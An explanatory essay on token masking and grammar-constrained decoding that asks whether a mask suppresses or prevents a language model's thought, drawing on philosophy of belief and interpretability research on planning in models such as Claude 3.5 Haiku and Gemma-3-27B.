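# Token masking and grammar-constrained decoding: do they suppress a language model's thoughts or prevent them?

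## How a language model writes and how a mask removes words

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model can write only the tokens in its fixed vocabulary, which often has more than a hundred thousand. Token masking controls the output from outside the network. At every step, the software that runs the model rules out some tokens, and the next token must come from those that remain. Developers mostly use masking to get output that another program can read, in a format such as JSON, which represents data using braces, quotation marks and named fields. When a formal grammar determines which tokens to rule out, engineers call this grammar-constrained decoding.

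Most of what a mask removes is unimportant, such as a trailing comma or an opening like "Sure, here is your data". Sometimes, though, the mask blocks the first word of a piece of reasoning, and then it is harder to say what was removed. The answer depends on the order of the steps a model takes when it writes.

### The writing loop

A language model writes in a loop. At each step, the software gives the network the text so far: the user's question, any instructions, and the reply up to that point. The network processes this text in a single run, called a forward pass, which produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and researchers study them to learn what the model represents.

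A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The software turns the logits into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies the ratio of its probability to any other token's by about 2.7.

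The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It appends the chosen token to the text, and the next pass runs on the longer text. The loop stops when the software chooses a special token that marks the end of the reply, or when the reply reaches a length limit.

A pass produces scores for the next token only, so a sentence of twelve tokens takes twelve passes. Later passes can use the activations from earlier positions, which the software usually stores to avoid recomputing them. Those activations depend only on the text, so changing the scores after a pass can affect later passes only through the token that the software appends.

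### Where the mask acts

The software applies the mask after the forward pass and before it chooses a token. *Constrained Decoding*, part of the documentation for the XGrammar software library, describes the mask as a row of ones and zeros, one for each token in the vocabulary. The software sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, softmax gives those tokens a probability of exactly 0, and the software draws from the rest.

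The same operation can be written in probabilities, as Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, do. In slightly simpler notation, with $V$ for the set of permitted tokens:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{Z} \ \text{ if } i \in V, \quad p'_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j \in V} p_j$$

$Z$ is the feasible mass, the share of probability that the model gave to permitted tokens before masking. A value close to 1 means the mask changed almost nothing, and a value close to 0 means it removed tokens that held nearly all the probability. If $Z$ is 0, the formula fails because there is no token left to draw. Nguyen and colleagues assume that this never happens.

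A small example shows the effect. Its numbers are invented. A user asks "Is 91 prime?", and the developer has set up the software so that the reply can only be "Yes" or "No". The first forward pass ends like this:

| First token of the reply | Logit | Probability before the mask | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let" | 5.00 | 0.70 | 0 |
| "Yes" | 3.75 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| "No" | 2.54 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
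| everything else together | | 0.04 | 0 |

The feasible mass is 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26, and 0.20 divided by 0.26 is 0.77. "Yes" is about 3.3 times as likely as "No" before the mask and after it, because the mask only rescales the survivors. (Over a whole reply the rescaling can distort the probabilities in less obvious ways.)

In the example, "Let" is the start of "Let me check, 91 is 7 times 13", and the reply would then have said that 91 is not prime. So the masked reply is wrong about three times in four, on a question that the unmasked model would mostly have answered correctly. Researchers disagree about whether real format rules damage reasoning in this way, and the numbers here are not evidence because they are invented.

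The mask acted after the pass that gave 0.70 to "Let" had finished, so that pass ran exactly as it would have without a mask. The later passes never ran, from the one that would have read "Let" and scored "me" to the one that would have scored "7". The masked continuation is the forbidden token together with the text that would have followed it. There is no single such text, because with random sampling "Let" could also have led to "Let's see" or to a botched factorisation.

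### From a grammar to a list of permitted tokens

For a yes-or-no reply the list of permitted tokens hardly changes. For JSON it changes at every step. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains this with a very small schema, a schema being a developer's description of which fields the output must have and of what type. This one requires a single field named "value" that holds a number, and allows no other fields. A reply that fits:

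```
{"value": 7}
```

On the way to this reply, the permitted tokens shift as follows.

| Text so far | Permitted next, for example | Forbidden next, for example |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | an opening brace, alone or with a quotation mark | "Sure", "Let", any digit |
| `{"val` | `ue` | another opening brace |
| `{"value": ` | a digit, a minus sign | a quotation mark, "seven" |
| `{"value": 7` | another digit, a decimal point, the closing brace | a comma, since no second field may follow |

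To produce such lists, OpenAI's software first converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building larger units out of smaller ones. After each token, it uses the grammar and the text so far to work out which tokens can come next, and masks the others. A parser keeps track of the position in the grammar. Parsers also check whether computer code is well formed, but this one has to work on unfinished text. In XGrammar, the parser takes in the latest token, updates its position and fills in the next mask.

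This has to be fast, so the engines prepare the grammar in advance. OpenAI said the preparation takes under ten seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complicated one, and only on the first request. A simpler device, the finite-state machine, would work for a schema like the one above, but it fails on structures that nest to any depth because it cannot in general match each opening bracket with its closing one.

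*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that the method works with any rule for choosing the next token, greedy or random. It also notes that one string can correspond to several token sequences. Three opening brackets in a row, for example, may be three tokens, or a double bracket and a single one. A grammar written in characters therefore has to be translated into the particular model's tokens.

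The parser checks only the form of the output. In the third row of the table, it accepts any digit, and OpenAI warned at the launch that a reply can fit its schema and still contain mathematical errors.

### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Nguyen and colleagues sort constraints into three kinds by what they restrict, and the distinction matters a good deal for the question of thoughts.

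A format constraint fixes the form of the output but not its content. In the experiments, the reply had to be JSON with an answer field that could hold any string.

A validity constraint rules out answers that cannot be right given the task. Answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the mask allowed only those numbers. For a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of four names, the mask allowed only four-letter answers.

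A reasoning constraint restricts the steps a model takes to reach its answer. For example, it can require the model to begin with the words "Let's think step by step". A rule that forbade those words would also be a reasoning constraint.

The categories are defined separately, but one mask can belong to two of them. In the "Is 91 prime?" example, the developer wrote a validity constraint, which is harmless in itself because every correct answer is either "Yes" or "No". But because the mask applies from the first token, the model can't write out any working before it answers, so the mask also acts as a very strict reasoning constraint. If it applied only after the model had reasoned freely, it would restrict only the answer.

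### Where masks are in use

In 2023, developers could apply a grammar only if they had access to the model's full probabilities at every step, which OpenAI's commercial service did not provide. Since then, model companies have built the masks into their own systems.

OpenAI launched its schema interface in August 2024. Anthropic followed with a public beta in November 2025 and, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), a general release in February 2026. Anthropic's current documentation, *Structured outputs*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and describes the mechanism as constrained sampling with compiled grammars. Google has a schema interface for its Gemini models, and its *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* lists the feature among the tools developers use most.

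People who run open models themselves get the same thing from the serving software. The open-source engine vLLM can build a mask from a JSON schema, a text pattern, a full grammar, or a list of choices, as its manual page *Structured Outputs* describes. The page's example of a list of choices asks for the sentiment of a sentence and permits only "positive" and "negative", which is the mask from the 91 example with different words.

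Masks are also widely used for tool calls, which are structured messages a model writes to start another program, such as a flight search. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a booking system that needs the number of passengers as an integer. A mask makes the model write 2 where it might otherwise write "two", or put the digit in quotation marks, and cause the booking software to fail. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's Responses interface tries to apply a strict schema to tool calls unless the developer opts out, so a developer can be using a mask without having asked for one.

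Lists of banned words work a little differently. OpenAI lets developers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token before the draw. A bias of −100 divides the token's odds by $e^{100}$, roughly a 1 followed by 43 zeros, so it is in effect a mask. In an earlier version of its help page, OpenAI banned "time" and had a model continue "Once upon a". The model wrote "midnight dreary", completing the opening of Poe's *The Raven*. On the current page, OpenAI bans "pot" from a sentence about making soup and suggests that the model may write "saucepan" instead. OpenAI also warns that a banned word can reappear with a capital letter or as several smaller tokens. Because the ban applies only to specific tokens, the model may still write the word or express the idea using others.

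Output produced under a commercial mask can also fail to match the schema. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a safety refusal overrides the schema, and a reply that reaches the length limit may end before its JSON is complete.

A more important gap in the mask's coverage is deliberate. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply, and Anthropic applies the reply's grammar only to the reply. A model with thinking switched on could write "91 is 7 times 13" in its reasoning and read it back before giving the masked "Yes" or "No". The 91 example describes a model that answers without writing out reasoning first.

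### Requests, prefills and training

Developers have other means of getting a one-word answer or a tidy piece of JSON, and they act at different points in the loop.

One method is to ask for the format in the prompt. The network reads an instruction such as "Answer only Yes or No", so the instruction changes the activations and the logits, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. In the 91 example, it would probably move probability from "Let" to the two permitted words before any mask was applied. In practice, developers and providers combine prompting with masking. Anthropic adds an explanation of the required format to the model's instructions whenever a developer uses structured outputs. XGrammar advises developers to describe the format in the prompt as well, because the mask affects only the sampling and the model's own probabilities should already fit the format as far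 as possible. If a model behaves differently under a schema, the cause may therefore be the mask or the added text.

A prefill is text that a developer inserts at the start of the reply as if the model had written it. A prefilled opening brace makes JSON likely but, unlike a mask, doesn't rule out any later token. A mask that permits only one token has the same effect on the text as prefilling that token. Anthropic does not allow prefills together with its JSON outputs, and Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* reports that by April 2026 Anthropic's newer models no longer accepted prefills at all.

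Training changes the network, and with it the logits for every text the model reads. A model with enough training in one-word answers would give "Let" almost no probability even without a mask, so a mask would have almost nothing to remove. In OpenAI's launch figures, training brought a new version of GPT-4o to 93% on the company's test of complicated schemas, and adding the mask brought it to 100%.

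Of these methods, only the mask leaves the current forward pass unchanged and discards part of its result. When it turns "two" into 2, nothing of substance seems to be lost. This is less clear when it blocks "Let me check, 91 is 7 times 13". When the software removes "Let", one pass has ended with most of its probability on that word, and the passes that would have written out the factors have not begun. The model may already have had the thought that 91 is 7 times 13 and lacked only the means to express it. It may only have been disposed to have that thought, and would have had it if the writing had continued. Or there may never have been such a thought for the mask to act on.

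## What would count as a thought in a language model

The word "thought" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean a content, such as that 91 is 7 times 13, which people could think long before anyone built a computer. It can also mean a state or event in a particular thinker, who has the content in mind at one time and not at another. A mask cannot affect the content, so the question is whether the model was ever in the state, or would have been without the mask.

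Philosophers disagree about which states count as thoughts. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) use "thought" broadly, for both the judgements a thinker is making at the moment and standing beliefs and desires. They take thinking to involve moving from one thought to another, and assume that both thoughts and thinking can occur without consciousness. This usage has the advantage of leaving aside whether language models have experiences.

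### Thinking it now, or being ready to think it

*Belief* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes dispositional from occurrent belief. It introduces the distinction with the sentence "Corina runs a six-minute mile," which can be true while she is asleep because it describes what she is prone to do, not what she is doing. Similarly, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely crosses his mind. He has the belief occurrently when it does and only dispositionally the rest of the time.

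Philosophers often use the distinction between occurrent and non-occurrent states without explaining it. Bartlett (2017), in *Occurrent states*, proposes that occurrent states are active states. Bartlett rejects two common explanations, that occurrent states are the conscious ones and that non-occurrent states are dispositions. On Bartlett's account, researchers can look for activity in a neural network's forward pass without first deciding whether the network is conscious.

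Robert Audi drew a further distinction in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994). A person with a dispositional belief has the content in memory and only needs to retrieve it, while a person with a disposition to believe would form the belief on considering the matter. For example, someone who learned the thirteen times table at school believes that 91 is 7 times 13 even while thinking about something else, but someone who never learned it and would work it out in half a minute with a pencil is only disposed to believe it.

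The line is not always sharp. Most people who know that there are eight planets have never considered whether there are fewer than 412. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Daniel Dennett one proposal, that people implicitly believe whatever they could swiftly derive from their explicit beliefs. But swiftness comes in degrees, and under this proposal everyone would have endless beliefs about planets. Under Audi's distinction, most of these can be dispositions to believe instead.

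A language model could be on either side of the line. It may store the fact about 91 in its weights, the numbers set in training and fixed during a conversation, where a single pass can retrieve it, or it may reach the fact only by writing out several steps. If it immediately answered "91" when asked for 7 times 13, that would be some evidence that the fact is stored, although multiplying two numbers is easier than factoring their product. The probability of 0.70 on "Let" in the earlier example doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a model might begin "Let me check" in either.

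### Four candidates

The simplest candidate for a thought is the text a model writes. On this view, a model has the thought that 91 is 7 times 13 when it writes words that state it. The engineers' phrase "chain of thought" suggests this view. The view makes it very easy to find out what a model has thought, but people more often assume it than defend it. It implies that if masking stops a model from writing a continuation, the model never has the thought that the continuation would have stated.

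If any text in a model's reply counted as its thought, a developer who prefilled a reply with "The moon is made of cheese" would give the model a thought before the network had done anything. A stricter definition could require that the words come from the network's own scores, but the masked "Yes" would then be hard to classify. The network gave it a probability of 0.20, and it became the most likely reply only because the mask removed "Let". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues, more radically, that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. If so, "91 is 7 times 13" would state nothing when a model wrote it, and it could hardly be a thought on its own. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say something about what happens inside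 the model.

A thought could also be an internal state that has content and guides what follows. Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept a similar view of human belief. On this view, a person who believes something has a mental representation of it that plays a role in their thinking, for instance by being available for reasoning and planning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend a demanding version, in which beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and the laws by which a mind acquires, stores and changes beliefs determine what those relations are.

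In a language model, the state would be a pattern in the activations. To establish that the model had the thought about 91, researchers would have to find a pattern that represents 7 and 13 as factors of 91, and then show that altering the pattern changes what the model goes on to write. Whether networks can meet the philosophers' standards is disputed. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews theories of belief, from the least to the most demanding about internal structure, and finds that almost all of them suggest that language agents, which are programs built around a language model, can have beliefs. For the stricter theories, Gottlieb and colleagues cite work that points the other way. It suggests that current networks do not assign items to the slots of a general rule, as people do when they apply "if x is F, then x is G" to any x.

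Under this candidate, no one can tell whether the masked continuation was a thought without examining the model's activations. The mask did not change the activations of the first pass. They may have carried the information that 7 and 13 are the factors, or only something like "this kind of question needs working out". In the second case, the model did have a thought that the mask kept out of the output, but not the thought that 91 is 7 times 13.

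Other philosophers, called dispositionalists, think that what is inside a being hardly matters to whether it has beliefs. In their view, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in the appropriate ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien of unknown constitution who becomes a tax lawyer and follows American football. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is or isn't in his head.

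Dispositions are usually hard to measure, but a language model comes with probabilities. Let $x$ be the text so far and $c$ a content, such as that 91 is 7 times 13. The strength of the model's disposition to write $c$ is the total probability of all the continuations $y$ that state it:

$$D(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ states } c} P(y \mid x), \qquad P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

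The second formula gives the probability of one continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For "Let me check, 91 is 7 times 13", the first factor is 0.70. If the other factors multiply to 0.5 (an invented number, like the rest of the example), this wording has a probability of 0.35. Other wordings of the same content add to the total. The first pass gives only the 0.70, and the other factors require later passes, so "read off the probabilities" understates the work.

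A single number of this kind is much less than a belief. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel defends a modern version of dispositionalism that appeals to dispositions to think and feel as well as to behave. Someone who believes that 91 is not prime will leave it off a list of primes, use the fact in other problems and be surprised if a calculator shows otherwise. If belief requires dispositions to have conscious experiences, a model without experiences would lack those dispositions, but narrower versions of dispositionalism don't include experience.

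The model in the example fits the profile only in part. It would usually conclude that 91 is not prime if it could write freely, but it leans towards "Yes" when limited to one word. Schwitzgebel's account allows for in-between cases like this, in which it is not quite right to say either that a person has the belief or that the person lacks it. His main human case, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008), is someone who sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal but often behaves as if they were not. The model is inconsistent in a similar way, though its inconsistency is between a quick answer and a worked one, which is less troubling.

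On the dispositional view, the masked continuation reflects a disposition that the network had before the mask and still has afterwards. Audi called the circumstances in which a disposition shows itself its realization conditions. Salt in a dry jar is still soluble, but it doesn't dissolve because the realization condition, contact with water, is missing. Similarly, the mask keeps "Let" out of the text without changing the network's disposition to continue from "Let". This disposition is not an occurrent thought, though. A strict dispositionalist may even have to deny that there are occurrent beliefs, since a passing thought only manifests a disposition.

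The last candidate is the running of the whole loop. The thinker is then the network together with the software that draws the tokens and the text that accumulates, and a thought can take any number of passes. This fits the fact that working something out usually takes several steps. The view also has some support in the philosophy of mind. Bartlett (2017), in *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States*, treats occurrent states as processes and argues that a functional state, as philosophers usually conceive of it, cannot be one. He is writing about conscious experience, so applying his point to software is an extrapolation. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, draw the boundary of the system in about the same place, around the model, the sampling and the user interface. But they deny that this system has any beliefs or goals of its own,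 so they do not defend the view.

If thoughts are runs of the loop, the thought that 91 is 7 times 13 did not take place, because only one pass ran before the loop continued with a different token. Oddly, the mask would then be part of the thinker, since it is part of the loop, and masking would be less like gagging someone than like giving them a different mind. A comparison by Gottlieb and colleagues suggests otherwise. They liken adjusting temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is, to wiring electrodes to a person's brain so that they think of food whenever they try to solve an equation. This changes what happens next but doesn't show how the person's thoughts were connected before. A mask acts at the same stage as temperature, so it is natural to treat it as another electrode. The developer can also switch it off and have the same network as before.

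### The view that language models have no thoughts

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, would say that there are no thoughts for any of the four candidates to identify. They argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. But thinkers are by their nature rational, so ChatGPT does not think.

According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang consider a subject rational if it mostly makes correct inferences, meaning inferences whose premises entail or support the conclusion. A language model falls short of this standard because its evidence would be about words. It might have learned that the characters "7 times 13" often come after "91 is". But nothing about the number 91 follows from that, just as nothing about Paris follows from the number of letters in "Paris". If the model's conclusions were also about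 words, its inferences might be correct, but it would be thinking only about tokens.

The other premise, that thinkers are rational, allows for ordinary human bias. Stoljar and Zhang support it with the extreme case of a creature whose evidence never supports any of its conclusions. They think it is better to say that this creature is not a thinker than to call it a hopelessly irrational thinker.

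Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference. A maths teacher who marks a step as wrong does not conclude that the student made no inference. Making inferences is a way of thinking, so a model that was irrational in this sense would be a thinker. This reply works only if the model makes inferences, and Stoljar and Zhang could answer that if its conclusions never fit the evidence, there is no reason to call its transitions inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues do not claim that models infer. They hold that if language models think, they probably think only by association, as the idea of Paris brings up the idea of France. Further training changes these links the way repeated exposure and reward change an animal's habits. They argue that giving a model reasons in conversation cannot change its beliefs, because any beliefs would be in the weights, which stay fixed.

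That last step is open to question. Gottlieb and colleagues count momentary judgements as thoughts, and these would not require new weights. If the model writes "91 is 7 times 13", the next passes take those words as input, and the final answer may well change. Whether this counts as responding to a reason is debatable, but the fact that the weights are frozen does not settle the question.

But if Stoljar and Zhang are right, it is a figure of speech to say that a mask suppresses or prevents a thought. We can restate most of the original puzzle without the word "thought" by asking whether the pass that scored "Let" had already computed that 7 and 13 are the factors of 91, or whether only later passes would have done so. The answer has practical consequences, because information can influence the choice between "Yes" and "No" only if the network has already computed it.

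### Many continuations at once

In a popular description, the pseudonymous writer Janus called language models generators of a multiverse. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* explains that the model takes in a text and predicts the ways its writing might have unfolded, and these branching predictions form a kind of multiverse. This seems to offer a quick answer to whether masking suppresses a thought or prevents it. If the model already holds all the branches, it already holds the one that begins with "Let", and the mask has only hidden it.

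Shanahan and colleagues describe the possible continuations from any point in a conversation with a chatbot as a tree, since each possible next token could lead to many others. Sampling picks one path through the tree. They also describe the chatbot as a superposition of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters who could have produced the conversation so far. As the conversation goes on, fewer characters remain consistent with it.

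Shanahan and colleagues' best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. But if the user regenerates that last response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. They conclude that the chatbot never settled on an object at the start, whereas a human player would have. They add that a chatbot could settle on one by writing it down in a hidden monologue.

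The test depends on random sampling. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so the same object would come up every time, whether or not the chatbot had chosen it in advance.

The masked continuation is a branch of the tree, but this doesn't make it a thought, because the tree is mostly a description of what the network would do. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{60}$ possible sequences of twelve tokens, and one forward pass scores only the options for the next token. The comparison with physics can mislead here, because in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics all the branches continue, while in a language model the branches that the software doesn't follow stop. Shanahan and colleagues say they do not mean to imply that the characters are explicitly represented inside the system, in superposition or otherwise.

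### Whether a score is enough

At the first fork, however, the network did give "Let" a high score. The following is an argument against concluding from that score that "Let" must have been in the model's mind.

1. Assume that a model thinks a token whenever a forward pass gives that token a score.
2. Every forward pass gives a score to every token in the vocabulary.
3. So the model thinks every token in its vocabulary at every step.
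4. No thinker thinks everything it could possibly say at every moment.
5. So receiving a score is not enough for being thought.

Step 4 is the most open to objection. Someone could accept that a model reading "Is 91 prime?" faintly thinks "banana", a closing brace and a few thousand Chinese characters. But masks would then no longer be special, because ordinary sampling also discards every token but one. Even an unmasked model would have about a hundred thousand thoughts suppressed at each step, so it would not be very interesting that a mask had suppressed one more.

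A better reply is that only high scores count. In the same example, the forbidden token "Let" has a probability of 0.70. If "Seven", another forbidden token, which might have begun the reply "Seven times 13 is 91, so no", has a probability of 0.000001, then "Let" is 700,000 times as likely, a gap of about 13.5 between their logits. The network computed both numbers with the same arithmetic in the same pass, and it did not compute the words that would follow either token.

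The gap is large, but it is hard to see where along it thoughts would begin. Even in people, no level of confidence marks where belief starts. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery may be 99.99% confident of losing and still regard the matter as open, yet believe outright, with less confidence, that their son is at school. Token probabilities are even further removed from belief than human confidence is. A probability of 0.70 on "Let" is not 70% confidence in anything about the number 91, since "Let" by itself is neither true nor false.

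What the difference between 0.70 and 0.000001 does show depends on the candidate.

| What a thought is | Forbidden "Let" (0.70) | Forbidden "Seven" (0.000001) |
|---|---|---|
| Written text | No thought | No thought |
| Internal state | A thought about the factors only if the pass already carried them | The same, since it is the same pass |
| Disposition | A strong tendency to start this way, still present in the network | Almost no tendency to start this way, but perhaps a strong one to reach the same content through "Let" |
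| Running of the loop | A process that stopped after one pass and would probably have gone on | A process that would almost never have gone on |

The row for internal states matters most. Both the likely token and the unlikely one got their probabilities from the same forward pass, so if that pass had computed that 91 is 7 times 13, the information was present whichever token was chosen. A high probability may be a reason to look for a thought, but it doesn't establish one, since "Let" could just as well have begun "Let me think", written by a model that had not yet computed the factors.

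### Whether the rest of the sentence ever existed

The other argument concerns the words that would have come after "Let". It applies only to occurrent thoughts, since a disposition can exist without ever showing itself.

1. The pass that would have chosen "7" in "Let me check, 91 is 7 times 13" runs only if the software has appended "Let" to the reply.
2. The mask stops the software from appending "Let".
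3. So the model never computes the words "7 times 13" as part of this reply.
4. The model has the occurrent thought that 91 is 7 times 13 only if it computes those words.
5. So the model never has the thought, and the mask is what stopped it.

The first three steps follow from the way the writing loop works. A developer could run an unmasked copy of the model alongside and see what it wrote after "Let", but that continuation would be in that copy's reply. The conclusion in step 5 assumes that the model would have written the factors if it had been free to, which the example makes likely but not certain.

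Step 4 is the claim that planning would undermine, and how secure it is depends on what counts as a thought. If thoughts are written text or runs of the loop, step 4 is close to true by definition. If they are internal states, it is a guess about the network. A pass that ends in a score for "Let" may already contain information about later words, and experimenters have looked for this kind of planning. If the first pass turned out to contain the factors 7 and 13 and to use them in steering the reply, step 4 would be false, because the model would have had the thought before the mask acted.

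In the invented example, the other scores are weak evidence against an early thought. The first pass scored "Yes" above "No", but a network that had found the factors and used them to answer the question should have scored "No" higher. Still, the factors might have been present in the activations, available to later passes, without affecting the one-word answer.

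## Whether a model holds an idea before it writes it

Researchers have two ways to check whether a network's activations contain something, such as the factors 7 and 13, when it scores "Let". They can train a probe, which is a small separate program, to predict something such as a later word from the activations. Or they can intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the text changes too.

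A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not be using it. If a thought is an internal state that guides what follows, a probe can only find a candidate. Only an intervention can show that this state has that effect.

### The next few words and the reply as a whole

Early work looked only a few tokens ahead. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", for example, and they tested whether the pass that scores "New" already contains "York". They copied the activations from a single position and layer into the model while it was reading an unrelated text, and checked whether the original words came out. With a lead-in optimised for the purpose, they recovered the token after next about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a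 baseline built from word-pair frequencies. Accuracy rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% when that token had a probability below 0.3 to 95% when it was above 0.9.

In this test, the researchers supplied the next token, so they showed that the activations and the word "New" together yield "York". Simpler read-outs without this help were right only about a quarter of the time. Pal and colleagues also looked no further than four tokens ahead, counting the next one.

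Some properties of a whole reply can also be predicted from a model's activations before the reply begins. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, recorded the activations of eight small open models at the end of each prompt and trained probes on them to predict properties of the reply. The probes could estimate how long the reply would be and how many steps a maths solution would take. They also did clearly better than chance at predicting which of four animals would appear in a story and which of five options the model would choose in a multiple-choice question.

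The multiple-choice result is the closest to the 91 example, because the models were prompted to explain before answering. Probes could often read the answer before the explanation started. But these were everyday questions, such as where someone would go to be among people, and a model hardly needs written reasoning to answer them. A probe may also succeed just by detecting the question's topic, if that makes one answer likely. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the networks use the information the probes found.

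The researchers also ran some of the probes partway through replies. The probes did well near the start, worse in the middle and better again towards the end. The drop may mean that the model holds less of the later content when a mask acts halfway through a reply. But the researchers had trained these probes on activations from the prompt, so it may only mean that the model represents the content differently by then.

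Predicting the exact words further ahead is much harder. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained simple probes on ordinary text that three open models had continued. The probes got worse with every extra token of distance, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The probes had only 1,000 passages to learn from, so they could have missed something. Still, this is the best available evidence about ordinary prose, and it does not support the idea that a model has the rest of its sentence ready when it writes the first word.

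### A rhyme word before its line

Rhyme makes it easier to detect a word well before the model writes it, because the end of one line limits how the next can end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet. In the first line someone sees a carrot and has to grab it, and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers built a more readable imitation of the network, used it to identify features (patterns in the activations that respond to one recognisable thing), and tested their findings on the model itself. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

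The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model ended the line on its other candidate, "habit", and changed the words leading up to it. It wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison that had led up to "rabbit". The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line on the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, changing these features had an effect only at the line break.

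Masking a word is quite different from suppressing it inside the network, because a mask leaves the model's features unchanged. If a developer masked "rabbit", the model would probably still write "His hunger was like a starving" and then be unable to end the line with "rabbit". It seems fair to say that the model had the word in mind and could not write it, provided that an active feature that shapes a whole line counts as having a word in mind. But the model also had "habit" in mind, so the mask would have blocked the stronger of two candidates.

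Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether their tools missed the planning in the other poems or the model sometimes improvises.

How much planning other researchers find in open models depends on what they count as planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which a model writes token by token and picks a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. It counts a model as planning only if a representation of the later word is active early and influences all the tokens that lead up to that word. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues divide planning into forward planning, which creates the early representation, and backward planning, which uses it to choose the words in between.

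Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's activations over many lines ending in each sound, then added the difference between the two averages to the activations of a single token near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme and often the words leading up to it. One model had written that a bird was soaring "where true joy will sing", and after the change it wrote "bathed in a golden light". The method also affected the choice between "a" and "an" in answers to questions that called for a single noun. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with one billion weights.

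*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Steering the larger Qwen-3 models changed both the rhyme and the words before it, but the new words did not make the new rhyme any more likely. The models planned the rhyme in advance (forward planning) but did not choose earlier words that led up to it (backward planning).

Ma and Rui compared two positions, the last word of the first line and the line break after it. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of three families. But when the researchers replaced the activations there with those from a line with another rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer, while the other two models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, hardly changed their rhymes. Those two continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

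Ma and Rui report that in most open models steering works at the last word of the first line, which seems to weaken Maar and colleagues' claim of universal planning. Changing the activations there may only change the model's representation of how the first line ended. A model can match the sound of "wing" when it reaches the rhyming word, without having chosen "sing" in advance. So the evidence for a planned word is good for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B, but for many other models it may show only that the model has a sound to match.

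### Steps that the model never writes

A network can also use content that would not have appeared in the text. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". Features for Texas were active during the pass. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model wrote "Sacramento" instead. So the network had worked out the state and used it to find the capital in one pass, without writing "Texas".

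This is the planning result most relevant to factoring 91. It shows that a single pass can compute an intermediate step and use it to determine the answer. If the network computed 7 and 13 in the same way, the factors would be present before the mask removed "Let". But factoring is harder than recalling where Dallas is, and the experiment doesn't show that a single pass can do it.

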